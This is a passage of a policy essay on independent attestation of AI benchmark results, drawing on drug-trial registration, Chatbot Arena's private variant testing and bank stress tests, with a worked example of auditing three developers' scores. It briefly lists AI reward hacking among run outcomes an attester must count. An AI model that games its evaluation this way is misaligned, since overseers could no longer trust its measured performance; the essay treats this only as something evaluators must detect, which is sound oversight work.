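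With public funding, the attester takes no money from the developer. UK AISI is already funded this way. Taxpayers bear the cost, and government pay scales make it hard to compete for staff. A government also has its own interests in AI, and its priorities can change quickly. In 2025, the new US administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name, and gave it a brief more focused on standards and national security. A fixed multi-year grant to an attester outside the ministry would offer some protection.

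The Gujarat trial supports using several of these together, and a voluntary version could start with a common fund, a random draw from an approved panel and re-checks of one test in ten. Its weak point would be access, because unless a law or a binding contract requires developers to admit whichever attester is drawn, a company can use security as a pretext to refuse one it doesn't like.

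## Registering the evaluation in advance, as drug trials are

An attester with full access and full control of its report can still mislead readers if it chooses the harness, metrics and runs after seeing the scores. With enough options, some combination will give the result somebody wants. Drug trials had the same problem, and medicine's main answer was registration, in which whoever runs a trial files a dated public plan before the first patient joins. About twenty years of trial registration give a fair idea of what it could do for AI evaluations.

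### How a trial registry works

The US National Library of Medicine has run the largest trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000. The company or institution responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, enters the treatment, the condition, the comparison group, the eligibility criteria and the planned number of patients. It also names a primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the trial succeeded, and states when it will be measured (for example, the change in a depression score after eight weeks). It lists secondary outcomes separately. The sponsor can edit the entry later, but the registry keeps every earlier version with its date.

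Medical journals were the first to put effective pressure on sponsors to register clinical trials. A 1997 US law required registration of trials for serious diseases, but many sponsors ignored it. In 2004 the members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which include *The Lancet*, announced that their journals would not publish any trial that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 unless the sponsor had registered it before the first patient enrolled. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that entries rose from 13,153 to 22,714 over that period.

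Congress followed in 2007 with a law that covers most drug and device trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except the earliest safety studies. It gives sponsors until 21 days after the first enrolment to register, which is laxer than the editors' rule. It also requires them to post results, generally within a year of the last primary-outcome measurement, and sets fines of up to $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation. A rule in force since January 2017 extended results reporting to products the FDA has never approved and required sponsors to submit the full protocol and statistical plan. The World Health Organization sets the minimum list of items a registration should include, now 24, and links national registries through one search portal.

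Staff at the National Library of Medicine check registry entries for completeness and consistency, and would query a record in which patients slept 30 hours a day. They can't tell whether a plausible number is true because they don't see the patients' data. When a company wants a drug approved, the FDA obtains the data on individual patients, repeats the company's analysis, and inspects some of the trial sites. A registry of AI evaluations would also only record plans and results, so the attester would have to do the kind of checking the FDA does.

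### What registration changed in medicine

To get a drug approved, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, so the agency's reviews show which trials are missing from the journals. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in articles that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as failed or doubtful. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's reviews.

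"Did not appear" needs qualifying, because *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own but only nine were completely absent. The other 23 appeared only in articles that combined several trials, and those articles gave the individual result on the original question for just 22% of the trials published this way. An index that averages many AI benchmarks can hide a poor score just as easily.

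*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) updated an earlier study with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals faithfully reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. The share of negative trials reported faithfully rose from 11% in the earlier study to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half. Registration may explain some of the improvement, though these are few trials of one class of drug. The update's list of trials also shows a limit of registration. Five negative trials of the drug vilazodone have no registry number and never reached a journal, while the drug's two positive trials were registered and published. The five probably ran before the editors' rule. Turner and colleagues could find them only because the FDA had them on file.

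*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. About half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which their investigators could have presented as the primary outcome if nobody had known the original plan.

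The later trials were registered and the earlier ones were not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary treatment had improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and researchers may already have found the treatments with large effects. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the drop, but that doesn't rule out either of these explanations. The fall from 57% to 8% is large enough that registration probably contributed, though by an unknown amount.

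Sponsors have often ignored the duty to report. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted 41% of them on time and 64% at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful more and had announced no fines. The journal editors, by contrast, got thousands of registrations within months because researchers wanted to publish in their journals.

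Sponsors and authors can also register a trial and report it on time, but report different outcomes from the ones they planned. The COMPare project at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its registered plan (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, and each added about five outcomes without declaring them. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. Editors at one of the five, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected that the team had relied too mechanically on registry entries and missed legitimate changes. That may explain some of the cases, but authors can declare a legitimate change in a sentence. All five journals had endorsed guidelines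 that ask for this, but apparently nobody was comparing the articles with the plans before publication. For an AI evaluation, the attester would have to make that comparison before signing.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could privately test many unreleased versions there and publish only the score they liked. In the three months leading up to the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 versions, or 43 including those on the site's separate image leaderboard. Google tested ten in the same period. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to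 the operator about how rarely its model appeared.

Picking the best of many variants inflates a score, just as picking the best of several runs does. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. A single variant has a 2.28% chance of scoring more than 4 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 will score about 4 points, or two standard errors, above the true level. Testing more variants adds little, since the best of 50 averages only 2.25 standard errors too high. These figures assume independent errors. On a fixed benchmark, all variants answer the same questions and so share some of the error, which makes the inflation smaller.

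Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by submitting one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about ±20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the copies' margins overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. If those are 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high.

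Arena has a better case against the paper's simulation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Those figures imply spreads between variants of roughly 65 and 27 points, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which is what chance would produce with a standard error of about 5 points. It also says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle, and that helping developers find their best model is useful.

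Its main defence is that votes keep arriving after release, so the selection effect fades. That works for a live leaderboard, but a fixed benchmark that a developer runs before launch gets no new votes. The nearest equivalent is for the attester to run the chosen variant again and count the result, whatever it is.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to ban the retraction of scores and to cap private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena did neither, though it promised to mark scores as provisional after heavy private testing. Its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, issued when the company was called LMArena, labels any model first tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. The policy of 30 April 2026 keeps the label and still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw. It doesn't commit Arena to publishing how many variants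 a developer tried. The policy is stricter for models already released publicly. Arena will not stop a test of such a model once it has begun and will publish the score, so a duty to report every run is evidently workable when the tester wants one.

The second problem in the Llama 4 episode was that Meta's leaderboard entry was a version customised to please human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the version Meta had released. Under the 2026 policy, a developer that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

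### A registration form for AI evaluations

The form below adapts the trial registry's entries to these problems. The attester would file it before its first scored run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | What the attester enters | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | A hash of the weights, with the system prompt and safeguards in use | Testing one version and selling another |
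| Benchmark version | Release number, and hashes of the task list and scoring code | Dropping awkward tasks afterwards |
| Harness | Software version, prompts, tools and retry rules | Changing software after a poor first score |
| Budget | Tokens, turns, time, reasoning effort and attempts per task | Raising or lowering the limits until the score suits |
| Number of runs | A fixed number, and how the attester will combine them | Publishing the best run |
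| Main measure | One score, such as the average share of tasks solved at the first attempt | Switching to a more flattering measure |
| Exclusions | How to count crashes, refusals and reward hacking | Discarding failures as technical faults |
| Stopping rule | When testing ends, and what would justify ending early | Stopping while the score is high |
| Report of every run | Every run started, finished or not, including the developer's earlier runs on this benchmark | Hiding runs |

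The budget field would add information that is now mostly missing. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) surveyed benchmark papers and developers' system cards, and found that no more than 21% of cases in any group reported the elicitation budget. The survey was itself registered, and only one of its three predictions held up. Another was that system cards would report budgets more often than benchmark papers, but they did so less often. Without the registration, the researchers could easily have presented that result as what they had expected.

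Drug trials show why a field on exclusions is needed. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a review which found that published antidepressant analyses mostly left out patients who had dropped out, some of them because the drug wasn't working. The analyses that regulators require include those patients, and their results were less favourable. In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a dropout is a run that crashes or times out, and a model that gets stuck on hard tasks will have more of these runs. Counting them as failures by default would be safest, with a named exception for faults in the attester's own equipment.

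A stopping rule matters even when the main measure is chosen honestly. Suppose a tester may run a benchmark up to five times and publishes the first score that is at least one standard error above the true value. The chance of getting such a score is 16% with one run and 58% with five. Each run would be genuine, and the tester could truthfully say it stopped as soon as it had a clear result.

For dangerous capabilities, the form also needs an entry on what the result would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only if they also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. If a developer has registered that it will treat a model scoring above 60% as hazardous, it can't easily dismiss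 a score of 63% by saying the test was too easy.

Developers will object that a public form reveals an unreleased model. US law already addresses a similar objection from medical device makers, who register on time but can have the entry withheld from the public until the FDA clears the device. The attester could place the form in escrow and publish only its hash, then publish the form when the model is released. If the developer cancels the model, the registry should still show that an evaluation took place. Otherwise, a developer could bury a result by cancelling the release under that name.

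### Proposals and pilots

The most detailed proposal is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. It divides an evaluation into six phases, from setting goals to drawing conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before collecting data, the evaluator files the plan in a time-stamped repository, publicly or with a trusted body. At the end of the sixth, the evaluator adds the final report and explains every deviation from the plan. The plan can change along the way, which is sensible because pilot runs often reveal broken tasks. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, but five are existing studies they rewrote in its format and the sixth is hypothetical, so nobody has yet shown that the protocol changes what evaluators report. They also note that UK AISI has said it uses preregistration.

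Researchers in related fields have discussed preregistration for some years. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) gave machine-learning researchers a short template to use on an example task, and several of them might have produced biased estimates without it. *Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that AI conferences and journals require registration, none of which required it at the time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) would have reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. All three are aimed at academic research, so their proposals would not reach a developer's launch post, which doesn't go through a conference.

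Hardly anyone registers evaluations in advance. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database of about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, with a field for a link to a registration. None of the benchmarks had the field filled in. A few registrations certainly exist, but the field is new and few people have had reason to complete it. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record also lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none.

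One of the few registrations is for *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of dates and amounts in Norwegian law. Its author published the plan at 16:18 on 16 October 2026, and the first log containing benchmark questions starts just under 13 minutes later. Checks before the plan was final had found a wrong answer in the key and answer formats that the scoring program couldn't read. The plan required the list of models to be published before any result, but the author saved it on a local computer ten seconds before the first log and published it the next day, after the runs and the analysis. The author declares this as a deviation. An outsider can verify when the plan was published but has to trust the local computer's clock for the list, so a registry should accept only outside time stamps.

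Another project removed the need for trust by registering tests of unreleased models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 models, then filed its protocol on 25 March 2026 with rules for which future models would qualify. Six qualifying models came out afterwards. The first, Grok 4.20, served as the main test and the other five as follow-ups. Nobody outside the companies that made these models could have run them before the filing date. An attester could use the same method by registering its plan for a developer's next model before training ends. The developer would still have the model first, but could not use knowledge of its performance to influence the plan.

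The software for filing is simple. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding pitch by the tool's developer, describes a system that puts nine fields into a file, hashes it and gets it time-stamped by an independent authority. Anyone can later check that the file hasn't changed. The developer concedes that the system can't yet link the filed plan to the run that followed, and that almost no one uses it. He also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government testing programme. The programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, but he could work out the rule for passing in only three of the studies. One assurance firm told him that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. If so, a registry would add little for that firm, though outside readers of a result may never see the plan.

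### What an attester needs because runs are cheap and private

An AI evaluation is easier than a drug trial to run in secret and register afterwards. A drug trial needs approval from an ethics committee, a supply of the drug, doctors, and patients who know that they are taking part, so many people know about it. In the United States the sponsor must also notify the FDA before giving an unapproved drug to people. Moore and colleagues (2018), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, estimated the median cost of the trials behind new drug approvals at $19 million. ARC Prize's run of Astra cost about $26,000, and many benchmarks cost far less. An engineer can run one overnight and delete the output. A developer could therefore run a benchmark fifty times, choose the version and settings that scored best, and then register a plan to test exactly those.

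Registration helps less with this than it does in medicine, but it has some use. If the attester runs the registered test itself, the developer's lucky scores don't carry over, because the attester's run has its own chance errors. The developer's choice of benchmark and settings still affects the result, as does any tuning of the model to that benchmark.

A developer can't report every run the way a drug sponsor reports every trial. Developers test versions of a model constantly during training, and readers would learn little from thousands of entries. Developers could instead register the number of earlier runs on the benchmark and the range of scores, with full details only for the versions they considered releasing. The attester would then have to check the count against records that the developer can't easily edit.

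Total computing time is too coarse a measure to reveal uncounted runs. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing spends about $27 million a day, and a 1% error in a day's accounts would hide ten runs the size of ARC Prize's. The attester needs the logs of the system that assigns jobs to processors, including each job's model version, program, and start and end times. It also needs a list of every saved version of the model and a log of who opened the benchmark files and when. The developer would need to explain any job that loaded the benchmark but doesn't appear in the count of runs.

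A developer could still edit these logs before handing them over. To make edits detectable, it could send a hash of each day's logs to an outside time-stamping service, starting well before anyone knows which benchmarks the attester will ask about. This wouldn't detect runs that were never logged. METR and Redwood got a fuller set of transcripts from OpenAI only after they pointed out gaps, so an attester should also test for completeness, for example by asking engineers to start a few jobs at random times and checking that they appear in the logs. Secure hardware can help with the official run. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot on a Google model in which the processor signed a hash of the software it was running. Such a signature could tie a registered plan to the run that followed, but it can't reveal runs on other machines.

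The best record of evaluation attempts would be one kept by someone other than the developer. If the organisation that maintains a benchmark keeps the questions and serves them only on request, it can count every attempt itself, as Arena can count private variants. Like the journal editors, it could also refuse to list any score without a plan submitted in advance. This only works for benchmarks whose questions the developer doesn't already have.

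## Setting one test for all companies, as bank supervisors do

Registration stops an attester or developer from quietly changing the plan after seeing the score, but it doesn't make two developers' scores comparable. One developer may give its model 10 million tokens per task and another 100 million, and both may report their scores honestly. Bank supervisors had a similar problem when they wanted to know which banks could survive a deep recession, because each bank estimated its losses in its own way. Since 2009 they have run stress tests, in which they apply the same imaginary recession to all large banks at the same time and compare the results.

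### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital, and a bank with none left is insolvent. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, the two essential parts of a stress test are a scenario for the economy and models that estimate the resulting losses.

The supervisor first writes a scenario. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, house prices would fall by about 30% and commercial property prices would fall by 39%. It applied the same scenario to 32 banks. Each bank then sends the supervisor details of its loans and investments as they stood on a common date, 31 December 2025 for this test.

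The next part is the loss model, a set of formulas, fitted to past loans, that predict how many borrowers will default if the scenario happens. If a bank has $100 billion of credit-card loans, and the model predicts that borrowers owing 20% of the money will default and the bank will recover a fifth of what they owe, the loss is $16 billion. If the bank's losses of all kinds total $70 billion and it earns $40 billion in the meantime, its capital falls from $120 billion to $90 billion. Supervisors divide capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets. If those assets stay at $1,000 billion, the ratio falls from 12% to 9%.

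The supervisor publishes the projections for each bank. In the US, a formula adds the fall in the capital ratio, here 3 percentage points, to a year's planned dividends to set an extra capital requirement of at least 2.5%. This comes on top of a basic requirement of 4.5%. A bank that drops below its total requirement must restrict dividends and bonuses.

In the European Union, banks do most of the modelling themselves. The European Banking Authority (EBA) issues a common scenario and a detailed method, and each bank projects its own losses over three years. Supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) and in each country compare the projections with their own models and with those of similar banks. A bank that projects unusually low losses must raise its figure or justify it. The EBA has set no pass mark since 2016, but supervisors use the results when they tell each bank how much capital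 to hold.

The American design treats identical loans the same whichever bank holds them, but an error in the Fed's model affects every bank. The European design draws on what banks know about their own customers, but gives them a reason to make optimistic estimates. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used German loan data to study banks that were allowed to calculate their everyday capital requirements with their own models. These banks systematically understated their risks, and those with more to gain understated them more.

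### How the tests have done

The first big American test, in 2009, covered the 19 banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Supervisors projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the banks to raise a combined $75 billion in additional capital. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reports that most observers found the results credible and that uncertainty about the banks fell. It adds that the US Treasury had promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately. That promise may have reassured investors as much as the test did.

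The 2009 test was closer to today's European design than to the American one. Banks estimated their own losses first, and more than 150 supervisors and economists then challenged the estimates and changed many of them. So letting banks estimate their own losses can't by itself explain the poor record of the European tests that followed.

In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland needed an €85 billion international rescue, largely because of its banks. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a tougher test, with outside consultants estimating the loan losses, and told the same two banks to raise another €18.5 billion. The economy had worsened by then and the central bank had set a higher target, but these changes can hardly explain the whole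 difference between the two results.

The 2011 European test had a similar result, with eight failures and a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished the test's hypothetical recession with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than double the pass mark of 5%. Within three months Belgium had to buy its Belgian arm for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. Dexia had financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped lending to it. The test measured capital, so a bank could score well and still run out of cash.

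The conditions were also too mild. The 2010 test applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of their government bonds outside that category. When the EBA valued government bonds at market prices and raised the required ratio to 9% in December 2011, it found a shortfall of about €115 billion. Using the same conditions for every bank in July had made the results comparable but not informative.

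The most instructive failure is an older stress test, the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, American companies that buy or guarantee home loans. A 1992 law created a small agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to supervise them and required it to set their capital requirements using a stress test. The test had to be specific enough for anyone with the data to run, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. The test came into force in 2002. Fannie and Freddie passed comfortably for 24 quarters, until the government took control of them in September 2008. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

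OFHEO fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Frame and colleagues ran the published model on later loans. It predicted that about 0.5% would default within two years, but the actual rate was 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. In the early data, borrowers who had put down less than 10% of the price were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down over 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Refitting the same equations every quarter would have roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006.

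Refitting the model would not have saved the companies by itself. Under OFHEO's own scenario, the refitted model projected losses above the legal minimum capital for this risk only in late 2007, three quarters earlier than the original. The scenario assumed that house prices would rise for the first ten quarters and then fall 11% from their peak, but they actually fell 18%. The test also ignored loans that the companies had yet to make, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

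OFHEO could have revised its published model, but each change would have required a new round of formal rulemaking. Its budget also depended on Congress, which Fannie and Freddie lobbied heavily. Frame and colleagues think both discouraged revision. Their study can't separate the effect of publishing the model from the effect of the agency's weakness, and a stronger supervisor might have kept a published model up to date.

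### Should the supervisor publish its model?

For years the Fed gave only a broad description of its stress-test models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks "game the system" by taking risks that the models didn't capture well. Leitner and Williams formalized this concern in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The supervisor has only a noisy estimate, and passes the bank if that estimate is above a pass mark. The bank always wants the risky asset, but society benefits from it only if its crisis value is high enough. If the supervisor reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank buys the asset even when it knows that the estimate is too high. If the supervisor keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys only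 when

P × u > (1 − P) × c

where P is the chance of passing, u is the bank's gain from the asset, and c is the cost of failing the test. With u = 2 and c = 6, the bank must be more than 75% sure of passing. A bank with a bad asset expects a low estimate, so it stays away. Because the estimate is noisy, though, a bank may also avoid an asset that would be good for society.

The supervisor can lower the pass mark, which raises P and reduces this second problem. Leitner and Williams prove that if the supervisor can set the mark freely, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure. The reverse is true when banks differ enough and must all meet the same mark, because a mark low enough to reassure a cautious bank lets a reckless one take bad risks. In some cases it is best to reveal a little, such as whether the estimate is above a cutoff.

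Publishing the model can also make banks' portfolios more alike. If the model is lenient about one kind of loan, every bank has a reason to hold such loans, and the banks all lose money together if the model is wrong. Leitner and Williams suggest that even publishing the results for a few sample portfolios could have this effect.

The economist Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objects that keeping the models confidential prevents anyone from independently checking their accuracy. Leitner and Williams's theory leaves out this objection, because in it the supervisor's estimate is equally noisy whether or not outsiders see it, so outsiders can't help correct it. The lawyer Randall Guynn also argues that secrecy will eventually undermine the Fed's political legitimacy.

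The results were predictable despite the secrecy. Glasserman and Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that for banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were "nearly perfectly correlated". This was partly because the Fed's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilized, according to American Banker's *The Fed Stress Tests Have Become Too Predictable*. Some of this predictability is harmless, since a bank with the same loans should have similar losses in a similar scenario. But it suggests that banks can learn a good deal about a stable test by taking it every year, even if they never see the formulas. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios.

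Five trade groups sued the Fed over its bank stress tests on 24 December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) reports that they wanted the Fed to open the tests' design to public comment, not to abolish them. They complained of models "adopted in secret" and of unexplained swings in capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. A judge paused the case in May 2025 while the Fed worked on new rules. That October, both sides asked for a longer pause (ABA Banking Journal, *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit*, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the plaintiffs, still lists the case as pending on its page *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*.

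In 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years and opening its models and scenarios to public scrutiny. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted both changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. Every year, the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. Averaging begins in 2028 so that it includes only results from models that were open to public comment. Until 2027 the banks keep their existing requirements.

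The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would typically do this if results varied independently around a steady level. If a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its averaged requirement moves from (x₁ + x₂)/2 to (x₂ + x₃)/2. That is a change of (x₃ − x₁)/2, typically half as large as the change from x₂ to x₃. However, averaging also means that a real increase in risk has only half its effect on the requirement in the first year.

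Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the Fed's stress test changes, said the Fed would end up relying on a test that lacks credibility, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, calls the test "increasingly hollow" and wants the Fed to use it to look for weaknesses, not to set capital. 鲍 reports this view in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* and adds that all the large banks passed again in 2026 and then paid record sums to shareholders. Feldberg and Metrick's *Stress Tests and Policy* had already proposed a similar approach for normal times, with severe scenarios to reveal new risks and less pressure on individual banks to change their capital quickly.

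The Fed's reform runs some risk of the problem OFHEO had, because public comment slows revision and gives banks a chance to resist it. The Fed is better protected, though, because it funds itself and has a regular occasion to make changes each year.

Deciding what to disclose is easier for an AI attester than for a bank supervisor, because the attester can publish its method while keeping a reserved set of tasks private. Developers could read the scoring code, the budget and the rules for crashes, and outsiders could look for mistakes in them. A developer might still tune its model to the published format, but it would gain less than a bank that knows the formula used to calculate its losses.

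### What an AI attester can copy

Common conditions are the easiest part of the bank tests to copy. In a bank-style test, Astra and Sol would have had the same harness, budget and scoring rule on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI could have separately published the score from its own software, along with the conditions it used. Europe's bank tests in 2010 and 2011 show the risk of choosing conditions that suit everyone taking part. If a hacking test uses a small budget because all the developers prefer it, the scores will be comparable, but they will all be too low.

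Testing every company under the same conditions can also miss the same danger at all of them. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Fed had not yet started testing that bank, but its main scenario for the year assumed falling rates, so the test would probably have missed the danger. An attester could reduce this risk by adding a second set of conditions, such as a much larger budget, and changing it each year.

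Simultaneous testing is harder for AI than for banks because developers release models throughout the year. An attester could set a cut-off date, as the Fed does for balance sheets, and then spend a few weeks testing every leading model on sale that day. No developer could wait to see its rivals' scores before choosing its settings, and none would have extra months to train on leaked questions. METR examined four companies over the same period for its *Frontier Risk Report*, so a joint exercise is possible with voluntary cooperation. A model released between rounds could take the most recent test, if the statement gives the date.

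The European challenge process suits AI well, since developers will keep running their own tests and often know best how to get good performance from their models. The challenge has to include the underlying records, so an attester would check a sample of transcripts and logs before comparing scores. In 2014 the ECB similarly examined the loan books of 130 banks before relying on their stress-test projections, and found that the banks' assets were worth €48 billion less than their accounts stated. The attester should also look most closely at the scores that matter most to the developer, since the German banks understated risk most where they stood to gain from it.

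OFHEO's experience is a good reason to schedule revisions in advance. If the attester must review its tasks and conditions every year, it doesn't have to justify reopening them, and developers can't accuse it of changing the test to hurt a particular company. It should run a few older models on both the old and new versions, so that readers can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a weaker model. It should not copy the bank reform of averaging results over two years, because this year's model is a different product from last year's and the average wouldn't accurately describe either one.

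### What AI doesn't have

Bank supervisors have the legal power to demand data. The Fed collects detailed records of individual loans from every large bank, and bankers who falsify them can go to prison. An AI attester has only the access its contract gives it, and the White House accord is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out of a round. The attester could at least publish a list of the developers it invited and those that declined.

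Bank supervisors also have an agreed quantity to measure. Capital has a legal definition and a unit, so they can add a bank's losses on mortgages to its losses on credit cards. Nobody can add a mathematics score to a hacking score in the same way. Dexia shows that an agreed quantity can still be the wrong one, but AI evaluators have not yet agreed on any. For now, an attester can state how many tasks of a particular kind a model completes, but should avoid presenting this as a single figure for capability.

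The loss models in bank stress tests use decades of records of which borrowers defaulted and when. No comparable record links benchmark scores to the work an AI model later does or the harm it causes. Even OFHEO's 19 years of loan data became a poor guide within a decade, and AI models change much faster than mortgages. An attester should therefore report what it measured and not forecast real-world outcomes, although such forecasting is the central step of a bank stress test.

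AI evaluation results are easier to check than a bank's projections for a recession, because an attester with access and money can run the test again, while a bank supervisor cannot create a recession to see whether the projections were right.

### Accepting, adjusting or rejecting a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and developers A, B and C report that their models solve 72%, 81% and 84% of them. Each developer used its own set-up and says it allowed one attempt per task. After all three hand over the result and transcript for every task, the attester draws 400 tasks at random, so nobody knows in advance which records it will check. It then runs the three models on those tasks with the same harness and budget, allowing one attempt per task.

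The attester has registered its rule beforehand. It will accept a reported score if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the developer's result and its own lies entirely within 5 points of zero. The gap depends only on tasks where the two runs disagree. If the developer alone succeeded on b tasks and the attester alone on c tasks, out of n, then

gap = (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

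For A, b is 22 and c is 18. The gap is 1 point with a standard error of 1.6, so the interval runs from −2.1 to 4.1 and the attester accepts the 72%.

For B, b is 62 and c is 14, which gives a gap of 12 points. B's logs show that it gave its model five times the common token budget. When the attester repeats the 400 tasks with that budget, the gap shrinks to 1 point, so B's score is genuine but not comparable with the others. The attester subtracts 12 from 81 and states that the model solves about 69% of tasks under common conditions, with an interval from 65% to 73%. It can add that the model reaches 81% with the larger budget. Financial auditors use the same calculation, called difference estimation, to correct a company's stock records from a sample.

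For C, b is 85 and c is 13, a gap of 18 points. The gap is still 17 points when the attester uses C's declared set-up, so neither the harness nor the budget explains it. The attester gives C a deadline to respond, as European supervisors do with banks. The full logs then show that C's engineers restarted failed tasks and kept the first success, although C had declared a single attempt. The attester rejects the 84% because C did not obtain it as described, and signs only its own result of 66%, with an interval from 61% to 71%. If C had declared the retries, the attester could have adjusted C's score as it did B's.

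| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 72% | 81% | 84% |
| Attester's score, common conditions | 71% | 69% | 66% |
| Gap in points (95% interval) | 1 (−2.1 to 4.1) | 12 (7.9 to 16.1) | 18 (13.5 to 22.5) |
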